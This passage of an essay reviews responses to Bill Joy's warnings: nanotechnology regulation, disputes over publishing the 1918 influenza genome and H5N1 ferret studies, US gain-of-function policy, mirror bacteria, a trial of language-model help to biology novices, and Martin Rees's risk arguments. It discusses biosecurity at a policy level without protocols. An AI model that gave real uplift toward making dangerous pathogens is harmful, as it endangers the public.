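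The council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, looked at Drexler's proposals anyway. It found self-assembly feasible for making simple materials and devices. The committee thought that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates of factories that build things by positioning molecules, or how complex their products might become. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. Three years after the two men's debate, the official review had still not settled which of them was right.

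### Prince Charles and the British report

British newspapers took up the subject after the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, became concerned about nanotechnology. He had read about it in a report by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that wanted a moratorium on new nanomaterials. In April 2003 the press reported, under headlines about grey goo, that he had asked the Royal Society to discuss the technology's "enormous environmental and social risks".

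Charles said the following year that he had never used the expression and didn't believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. His concern was closer to Colvin's. He cited a retired Cambridge engineering professor who had compared possible surprises from nanotechnology to thalidomide, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women before learning that it caused birth defects.

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group, which reported on 29 July 2004. The group found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. It considered them too distant a prospect to concern regulators and discussed them in an annex.

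Regulators can't write useful rules for a machine that nobody knows how to build, so a lack of published evidence is a much better reason for working on other problems first than for concluding that such a machine can never be built.

The group was more worried about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are free to move about. A small particle has a lot of surface for its weight, which can make it more reactive than larger pieces of the same substance, and it may get into parts of the body that larger pieces can't reach. A substance that is safe as a powder might therefore be harmful in a finer form. The main recommendations were that:

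- regulators should treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, even when the substance itself was already familiar
- factories and laboratories should treat them as hazardous until they knew otherwise, and keep them out of waste streams
- nobody should release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted ground or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks
- an independent scientific committee should assess nanoparticles for safety before companies put them in consumer products, and the labels should list them.

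The government accepted much of this but did not fund the dedicated research centre the report had asked for. In 2007, the government's science advisers complained about how little it was spending on safety research.

Some of the ideas eventually became law in the European Union. Since 2013 cosmetics makers there have had to print "nano" after the names of nanoscale ingredients, and since 2020 the EU's main chemicals law has required specific information about substances in nanoscale form. Britain was still applying EU rules when both requirements took effect.

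Nanoparticles were a much easier problem for governments than grey goo. They already existed, so toxicologists could test them on cells and animals. They also don't copy themselves, so the harm they can do is limited by how much is produced in factories, which regulators can inspect. The rules that followed are useful, but they barely address the self-replicating machines Joy warned about.

### Assemblers in 2026

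Joy expected the breakthrough by 2020, but as of October 2026 it has not happened. No laboratory has a general-purpose assembler or a desktop nanofactory. Kurzweil's prediction was for the 2020s, so it could still come true, but there is little sign that it will.

The forecast relied heavily on news about molecular electronics. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, claimed to have made transistors from single molecules. An investigation the following year found that he had fabricated data. Other researchers in the field made honest progress, but chipmakers stayed with silicon and had little reason to develop tools that might also have helped build assemblers.

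Chemists have made progress on much simpler molecular machines. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with parts whose movement can be controlled. In 2013 a group at the University of Manchester built a molecule that picks up amino acids in a fixed order and joins them together. But it took hours to join a few, while a ribosome can join many every second, and the chemists had to supply a track for it with the amino acids already in place.

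The closest thing to a new form of self-replication came from biology. In 2021 American researchers reported that small clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells together into new clumps, which then did the same. Like the self-copying peptide in Joy's essay, the clumps only assembled ready-made parts, and they needed a dish full of loose frog cells to do it.

Protein design may be the most promising route. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers could start with proteins and use them to build better machines, and researchers can now design proteins that do not exist in nature. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The proteins mostly work in water and are made by living cells, as Smalley would have expected. They are useful for medicine and catalysis, but nobody has used them to build the dry, rigid machinery Drexler had in mind.

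None of this proves that assemblers are impossible. Very few people have tried to build one, and a failed twenty-year forecast is only modest evidence about what might happen in a hundred years. It is better evidence against Joy's urgency, since people turned out to have much more time than he thought, at least for nanotechnology.

### Whether Joy's essay made a difference

Joy clearly influenced the discussion. Freitas wrote his paper in response to Joy's essay, the science foundation's volume printed a reply, and the House committee's briefing cited the essay before any other source of concern. Without Joy, Congress might well have passed a research bill with less about society and nothing about self-replicating machines. His effect on spending and regulation is much harder to find. The initiative came before the essay, the act mostly funded more research, and toxicology and the ETC Group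 better explain the rules on nanoparticles.

Timing alone can't show that Joy was responsible even for the wording. American research programmes, most famously the Human Genome Project, had already funded work on ethics and society, and officials who remembered the fight over genetically modified crops had their own reasons to do the same. *Prey* had also appeared a few months before the hearing. Joy most likely made an existing practice easier to justify and added a few unusual items to the list of subjects.

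His essay may also have had an unintended effect. Once the public associated assemblers with the end of the world, scientists who wanted money for ordinary nanotechnology had a strong reason to distance themselves from the idea. *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a weblog post, argued that government and business had adopted Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying whose science was better. The post was evidently sympathetic to Drexler, and officials could have had good scientific reasons to prefer Smalley. But the act's change from molecular manufacturing to self-assembly is consistent with the complaint, and Drexler himself thought that a mistaken belief that molecular manufacturing was impossible had held back American work.

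If that is right, the United States did give up some of the research Joy feared, at least for a while, without inspectors or a treaty. Joy wanted people to leave assemblers alone because he thought they would probably work. Officials had done so because a Nobel Prize winner had told them that assemblers wouldn't work, so their restraint could end quickly if someone built one.

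## Engineered pathogens and the dispute over publishing the 1918 influenza genome

Joy wrote less about genetic engineering than about robots, and he illustrated its dangers mainly with the fictional "white plague" of Frank Herbert's novel. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" but had no real laboratory case to show how it might happen, though several emerged within about two years of the essay.

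### Mousepox, anthrax and poliovirus

In early 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus deadlier. They had altered it in the hope of making mice infertile, because Australia suffers plagues of mice. Instead, the altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, as well as many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so readers wondered whether someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine too. The team had hesitated to publish but decided it was better to warn people.

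A narrow ban of the kind Kurzweil preferred would have missed this experiment, because nobody would have thought to forbid a contraceptive for mice. Joy's account didn't fit the experiment very well either, since the danger came from pest control research and had little to do with commercial competition.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 changed American policy more than any experiment did. Congress required laboratories that held certain dangerous organisms to register and their staff to pass background checks. It also funded far more research, and biodefence spending at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. The money helped to produce new vaccines and drugs, but it also gave many more people experience with dangerous organisms, even though the FBI eventually blamed the letters on a biodefence scientist.

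In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook, New York, reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus using the published genetic sequence, without starting from any natural virus. Specialists had long assumed this was possible, and it took an expert team a great deal of work. But it meant that skilled researchers could use a published sequence in place of a stored sample, so destroying the last samples of an eradicated virus would no longer guarantee that it was gone. Dave Weldon, a Florida congressman, introduced a resolution criticising the journal for publishing the paper.

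### The Fink report

A National Academies committee, chaired by the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink, was already considering what to do about such work. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in October 2003 and as a book in 2004. It dealt with dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that could also be used to cause harm.

Fink's committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which species it infects. University committees already reviewed gene-splicing, and Fink's committee wanted them to review experiments of concern before the work began. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journal editors, and asked for a national board to advise everyone involved. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, discussed the proposed board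 in *Better Never Than Late* (2005).

This was relinquishment on a far smaller scale than Joy proposed, and may not have been relinquishment at all, because reviewers could approve the experiments. It also relied on researchers to recognise a dangerous experiment in advance, which the mousepox team had not done.

The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, and it first met in 2005, according to a National Academies timeline. The board had only advisory power. Its first serious test came within months, over the reconstruction of a virus that had disappeared, a type of experiment not included in Fink's seven categories.

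### October 2005

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 million people. Jeffery Taubenberger, a pathologist at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, had spent about ten years recovering the virus's genes from the preserved tissue of its victims. In the first week of October 2005, his group published the last of them in *Nature*, and a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Science* that it had reconstructed the virus. The virus quickly killed laboratory animals, according to *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. The full genome went into GenBank, a public database.

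Kurzweil objected first. On 9 October he called the release extremely dangerous and wanted the genome taken down (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*, 2005). He also worried that the reconstructed virus might escape from a laboratory. On 17 October he and Joy published "Recipe for Destruction" in the *New York Times*.

They called the publication "extremely foolish" and treated the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that no responsible scientist would publish exact plans for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was worse for two reasons. Making a virus requires no rare materials, as Joy had pointed out in 2000. A deadly virus that spread easily could also kill tens of millions of people or more, while a bomb in an American city might kill as many as a million.

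Kurzweil and Joy did not ask scientists to stop studying influenza. They argued that researchers could have published their conclusions, such as which gene seemed to make the virus so deadly, and shared the genome itself only with colleagues who had given security assurances. They admitted that un-publishing the genome was a bit like getting horses back into a barn. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for "international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications". They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, the remedy Kurzweil had always preferred.

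The bomb comparison is right about materials but leaves out skill, which turned out to be the main point in dispute. It also makes the 1918 virus sound more dangerous than it probably was by 2005. Descendants of the virus had circulated for decades and given many people some immunity. Doctors also had antiviral drugs, and antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918. A release could still have been a disaster, but the 1918 death toll was not a reliable guide to how many people would have died.

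### The case for publishing

Before the op-ed appeared, Anthony Fauci of the NIH and Julie Gerberding of the CDC had defended the work in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), arguing that it would help the world prepare for the next pandemic. They were mostly thinking of H5N1, a bird flu that had infected at least 116 people in Asia since late 2003 and killed 60 of them. H5N1 did not spread easily between people, and they hoped the 1918 genome would show which changes in it to watch for and lead to better drugs and vaccines.

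On misuse, Fauci and Gerberding wrote that the techniques were not new and were already available to anyone with the will and means to use them. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if others already had the techniques, the genome was the main thing they lacked, and it had just gone online. They also called a worldwide ban on such research "impossible and counterproductive", which may well be true but doesn't address a proposal to restrict who could see the sequence.

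They concluded that the "certain benefits" of such research far outweighed "any theoretical risks". But the benefits were uncertain too. They wrote in their own statement that the findings "could" have an immediate impact and "may" lead to new drug targets.

The journal defended publication partly by citing how the decision was made. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at MIT, wrote in an accompanying editorial in *Science* that people could be reassured because public agencies, scientists and journals had all taken part. Kennedy's later editorial describes a less orderly process. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science* had consulted the heads of the CDC and of Fauci's institute, and the federal office responsible for biotechnology. They all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the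 health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the new advisory board also examine the work.

The board unanimously endorsed publication and recommended making the information widely available. But Kennedy maintained that *Science* could and would have published whatever the board decided, citing a 1985 presidential directive under which the government should leave basic research open unless it classifies it. The board may have been right, but its approval was a weak safeguard. The board reviewed a finished paper in a hurry, for an editor who did not think he needed its permission. The CDC, one of the agencies vouching for the paper, had also paid for and carried out the reconstruction, so it was judging its own work.

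The protest had little effect, and the genome stayed online. The case study by the Federation of American Scientists says that the official explanations, which the news media quoted widely, tempered the public's response.

More than twenty years later, nobody is known to have used the published genome to cause an outbreak. This is some evidence against Joy and Kurzweil's fears, but they were worried about a rare event, and twenty years without one would be likely even if the chance were 1% a year. The benefits have been real but uneven. A new influenza pandemic began in 2009, but it came from a pig virus first detected in North America, while most of the worry had been about birds in Asia. Work on the 1918 virus then helped explain why older people had some protection, which supported giving scarce vaccine to the young first. A small group of approved researchers could probably have discovered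 this too, so it is not decisive evidence against what Joy and Kurzweil had proposed.

### The bird flu papers

In 2007 the advisory board proposed a framework for dual-use research that covered the reconstruction of extinct pathogens. In 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, because some virologists doubted it.

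On 30 November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. This was very close to what Joy and Kurzweil had wanted in 2005. The recommendation was only advice and, according to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, relied on the editors of *Nature* and *Science* to cooperate. At the end of January the board published its reasons, and Kawaoka argued that the work was urgently needed to prevent a pandemic, according to Foreign Policy Blogs (2012). The *New York Times* went further than the board and said scientists should never have done the experiments.

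Restricted publication then proved hard to carry out. Health officials in countries with infected poultry had good reason to see the details, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping the details from spreading further. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no such system could be ready soon and favoured full publication after a delay. The Dutch government did require Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and then granted it.

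In March the advisory board reversed itself after seeing revised papers. It was unanimous about Kawaoka's but split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. Kawaoka's appeared in May and Fouchier's in June. The episode exposed a gap in Joy and Kurzweil's proposal, which had assumed that scientists could keep a secret among themselves across borders. Such a system may still be possible, but people would have to build it before they needed it.

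In January 2012 the researchers voluntarily paused this line of work, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. That March, a new American policy required federal agencies to look for dual-use projects involving fifteen listed agents and toxins, including the reconstructed 1918 virus. New rules followed in February 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, says the 2005 dispute "blew over" but the 2011 one did not. He gives journalists some of the credit for that. The 2011 dispute probably also lasted because Fouchier and Kawaoka had made viruses that might never have arisen naturally, whereas the CDC had rebuilt a virus that had already existed in nature.

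### Accidents and the funding pause of 2014

Joy and Kurzweil had written mainly about terrorists, but by 2014 critics of research on dangerous pathogens were at least as worried about accidents. That summer CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory turned out to have shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the U.S. government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. People called these experiments "gain-of-function" research, an unhelpfully broad term because many harmless experiments also give an organism a new function.

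In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated the risk of a laboratory-acquired infection causing a pandemic. They multiplied a rate of about two staff infections per thousand laboratory-years by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak. That gives roughly a one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic for each year a laboratory does the work. Multiplying this by the possible number of deaths gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million people per laboratory-year.

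Fouchier replied that his laboratory was far safer than average and his viruses less dangerous than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. He calculated that such work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much special precautions reduce the risk. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 gives at least one reason to distrust Fouchier's estimate. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Laboratories were much less careful then, but few people at the time would have predicted such an escape.

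The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Alternet noted that the new rules covered any pathogen that might cause a pandemic, which made them broader than the pause, though they were less strict.

### From review to prohibition

The covid pandemic brought this dispute to a much larger public because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy to combine existing reviews of pathogen research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that research on extinct pathogens would get the highest level of scrutiny, and *The Dispatch* gave the 1918 strain as an example.

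President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, and suspended funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff saw the 2024 policy, write that the government introduced it and "then quickly rescinded" it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the president's order, while other researchers found its wording vague and too broad.

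The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, is the United States Government's (2026) policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research. It bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven were already in the Fink report, though Fink's committee had proposed reviewing such experiments rather than refusing to fund them.

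One of the seven outcomes is "generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct biological agent". The government rebuilt the 1918 virus in 2005 and told the public that the benefits were certain, but it would not now fund anyone to do it again. Joy and Kurzweil had only asked it to keep the genome private. The virus has not been strictly extinct since 2005, and the policy doesn't explain how this clause applies to laboratories that already have it.

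Projects near the boundary go to a single independent review body, which is meant to reply within 90 days. Scientists who realise that a project has crossed the boundary must stop and notify their funder within 24 hours. For violations, a researcher or university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review of risky papers, and ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the aim is not to impede publishing. In effect, the government has moved the decision from the journal to the grant application, which makes sense because in 2005 and 2012 reviewers saw the work only after it had been done.

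Some scientists dislike the result. The American Society for Microbiology thinks it will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, and one of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that's right, the rules have held up a good deal of research that is very unlikely to start a pandemic.

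Wain-Hobson has challenged opponents to name one case where making a pathogen more dangerous led to a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The challenge is fair, but the benefits of early research are often hard to trace, and some of the suspended projects don't look like the experiments he means.

The largest gap is in privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that federal policy mostly doesn't cover it and that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety. The new policy states that closing the gap will take legislation, which, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), is still for a working group to explore. Joy thought commerce was the main source of the danger, so he would presumably have started with privately funded research.

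### What a paper cannot teach

All these arguments about publication assume that attackers are held back by a lack of information. Joy went furthest, claiming in his essay that knowledge alone would be enough. The usual objection is that much laboratory skill is tacit. People who have it can't write it down, and others learn it by working beside them.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even they sometimes failed at first. Kathleen Vogel, one of the three researchers who studied the 2024 policy, argued that the poliovirus synthesis had likewise depended on craft skills within Wimmer's group. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet weapons programme, found that its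 factories struggled to use each other's methods until experienced staff came to help.

This is strong evidence against "knowledge alone" but weaker evidence of safety, because people can acquire tacit skill through training. Universities teach laboratory biology to many students, and almost all of them are harmless, but if the FBI was right, an expert sent the anthrax letters. Difficult procedures also become easier as companies turn them into kits and services. So Joy was probably wrong about complete novices and closer to the truth about a disaffected specialist, the kind of person Herbert's novel is about.

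The objection also suggests that orders for synthetic DNA are a better place for controls. A sequence does nothing until someone turns it into physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from companies. The United States has imposed new rules on these orders, which received "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Screening orders is a little like guarding uranium, a kind of control Joy had not expected biology to offer, although DNA is much easier to make than uranium is to enrich.

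### Help from language models

An AI system that answers questions might replace some of the help a novice would otherwise need from an expert. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Participants attempted harmless tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

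Those percentages come to about four people and five, so the trial provides very little evidence about the difference between them. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate, a study of this size would probably have missed it. The results for individual tasks are slightly more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been a small hindrance or a large help. The clearest finding is that most beginners failed with or without AI, which supports the people who stress tacit skill.

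Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only reason the participants failed. If so, the result is less reassuring, because developers can correct wrong answers much more easily than they can give a novice practical skill.

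The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now out of date, and as of October 2026 no comparable trial of newer ones seems to have appeared. Developers publish their own assessments in "system cards", the safety reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its assessment isn't independent, though the first statement is unflattering to the company. That statement also concerns people who already have money and skilled staff, so it doesn't contradict a trial in which beginners failed.

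The 2026 policy on pathogen research lets scientists use federal money to design dangerous organisms on a computer, provided they don't make the organisms and no country or institution "of concern" is involved. This is defensible if laboratory skill is the main barrier to making them, but becomes less so as the work requires less skill.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life almost always uses only one of them. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

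Living things recognise molecules largely by shape, so immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists set out the evidence in a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, major advances and a lot of money.

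Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is inference. It would be able to use fewer nutrients, which would slow it down. British government advisers have also said that its reversed chemistry might make it worse at infecting cells as well as better at evading them, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. The case for restraint holds even if the worst outcome is unlikely, because the benefits of making a whole mirror organism look small. Most useful applications, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, need only mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell.

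Several of the researchers who warned about mirror organisms had previously hoped to build them. Their decision is much closer to what Joy asked for than anything in the influenza disputes, because they identified a whole class of organism as too dangerous and stopped pursuing it before anyone knew how to make one. Few other cases will share their advantages. The field is small, nobody is making money from mirror bacteria, and the remaining work is expensive enough for others to notice. To convince people, the researchers had to describe the danger in detail, a risk that Joy and Kurzweil had criticised in 2005, though there was no genome to publish.

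John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that pretty much everyone considers creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea", but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Research that yields useful mirror molecules also brings a mirror cell closer, and scientists disagree about how far it should go. In 2026 a scientific panel advising the UN secretary-general warned about the risk of mirror life, RAND proposed a strategy for preventing its creation, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it, KZ24 reports.

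A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned the work by law and that scientists were divided over whether one should. For now, a privately funded laboratory would be deterred mainly by the disapproval of other scientists.

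## Martin Rees's book of 2003 and his bet on a biological disaster

Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* came out in Britain on 1 May 2003, three years after Joy's essay. An American edition, *Our Final Hour*, had appeared that March. The book covers the three technologies that worried Joy, along with nuclear war, asteroids, climate change and physics experiments that go badly wrong. It is best known for the fifty-fifty odds Rees gave our civilisation of surviving the century. He also predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him, and the result came to depend on where Covid-19 started.

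### Many fingers on the button

Rees summarised his argument in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article for Times Higher Education. In the twentieth century, only the few people who ran the nuclear superpowers could destroy a civilisation. Rees thought that new technology might give ordinary citizens similar power. If there were "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone.

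The argument depends on how small risks add up. Suppose a thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance every year of setting off a catastrophe. Together they pose a risk of about 0.1% a year, or just under 10% a century. If a million people each have that same chance, the risk is about 63% in the first year alone. Like Joy, Rees was worried about how much damage one person could do, as he explained in Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*.

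Rees doubted that the world would ever reach the extreme case, which he compared to a house of cards too tall to build. Long before then, he expected millions of people to be able to cause something as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might then wear society down until it went backwards. Civilisation would collapse in this scenario with most people still alive, and its early stage can be checked against events. No known biological attack since 2003 has killed nearly as many people as the attacks of September 2001, so that stage is either late or not coming.

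Rees thought an attacker could act without an organisation. He imagined a fanatic, or a "weirdo with the mindset of those who design computer viruses". The comparison shows that technically able people sometimes do pointless harm to strangers. It is a much weaker guide to how many people would attempt a biological attack, because people who write computer viruses mostly want money or attention, and very few of them would want to kill a million people.

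Interconnection makes each failure worse. Air travel spreads an infection, and news coverage spreads the fear of it. Robert Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had a recent example when he reviewed the book in "End of the world?", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Power grid operators had linked their networks so that local problems would average out, but on 14 August 2003 a local fault in Ohio cascaded through the grid and blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada. The blackout also put out the lights in Park's office, though Maryland was outside the affected grid and the houses around the campus still had power.

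### An experiment that might destroy the Earth

Rees was also concerned about experiments with a very small chance of unlimited harm. His main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the conditions just after the Big Bang. As Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, a review of the book, explains, people had imagined three accidents:

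- A collision might make a black hole that swallowed everything around it.
- Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, might reassemble into a "strangelet", a compressed object that converted whatever it touched into more of the same.
- Space itself might change into a different state, and the change would spread at the speed of light through the galaxy and beyond.

The best reassurance is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any machine can produce, have been striking the Moon and one another for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. Rees had made this argument in a 1983 paper with the astronomer Piet Hut on whether an accelerator could upset the state of space. The argument is weaker for strangelets, because the debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon flies off at high speed and might break up, while a collider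 can produce debris that is almost at rest.

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, derived an upper limit for the strangelet risk that works out at about one in fifty million over ten years of running. To get the expected loss, one multiplies the chance of the disaster by the number of people it would kill, which in 2003 was everyone, or about six billion:

6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 deaths.

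No committee would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so a risk of one in fifty million is less comforting than it sounds when everyone's life is at stake. But that figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate, so the calculation doesn't show that the collider was that dangerous. Most physicists thought the true chance was far smaller or zero.

The answer is much larger if future people count. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, with six billion people alive at a time and each living 75 years. That makes about 80 trillion future lives, and a one-in-fifty-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.6 million. Rees took this longer view. He thought life might eventually spread through the galaxy, and that people this century could prevent it from doing so.

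The safety argument might also contain a mistake. Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford later pointed out that when a calculation gives a tiny risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. If the chance of a serious error is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given an error is also one in a thousand, the combined risk is one in a million. The expected loss is then 6,000 people, fifty times the original figure. Those two inputs are invented, but only an unusually good safety argument would justify inputs small enough to ignore.

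Rees extended this reasoning to grey goo, calling it a form of Pascal's wager, after the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. Park put the chance of grey goo at zero, which makes the expected number of deaths zero even if grey goo would kill everyone. He argued that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they stop when the local food runs out. This is a good reason to think the danger is small, but it can't show that the chance is zero, because evolution has produced only some of the possible designs.

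Neither man resolved another problem with multiplying tiny chances by vast losses, which is that almost any experiment could conceivably destroy the world or lead to something that saves it. Park gave two examples of how research can protect people. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified an infection until the patient developed AIDS. And astronomers who discovered an asteroid on course to hit the Earth next century could now at least try to deflect it. Anyone who counts the speculative harms of research but leaves out such benefits will nearly always conclude that it should stop.

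### Who may accept the risk

Rees asked who should decide whether to go ahead with an experiment that has a real scientific purpose and "a very tiny risk of an utterly calamitous outcome". Park thought this was the most important question in the book. In 1999 the director of Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the dangers of the laboratory's collider. They found no cause for concern, and it began colliding gold nuclei the following year. Physicists were the right people to ask about strangelets, but they also belonged to the profession that wanted the results. The other six billion people who shared the risk had no say in how small it had to be.

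Asking everyone's permission would not work either, since someone would always refuse. It would be more practical for specialists to estimate the risk, preferably with some of them paid to look for flaws in the argument, and for a public body to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. This would at least stop the people who want the experiment from also choosing the standard it has to meet.

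*Our final hour* has a chapter called "Slowing science down?", according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue. Rees saw two obstacles to slowing research. Scientists can't predict how others will apply a discovery, and so much research is dual-use that people can't avoid all the risks without also losing the benefits. Even if governments agreed on which applications to forbid, Rees thought they would enforce the rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. He accepted much of Joy's account of the danger but had little confidence in Joy's remedy.

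Rees's proposals were modest compared with his forecasts. He wanted fewer disaffected people in society, and he wanted scientists to discuss the dangers with the public and put more effort into environmentally benign technology. He also seemed prepared to accept far more intrusive surveillance. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review in the *Independent*, complained that these proposals gave little cause for hope and that the later chapters drifted into cosmology. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Rees was wrong about the dangers.

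### What the fifty-fifty refers to

Rees wrote that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilization on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. He told Vision that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". In Bostrom's terms, such a global disaster would be existential only if the survivors could not recover.

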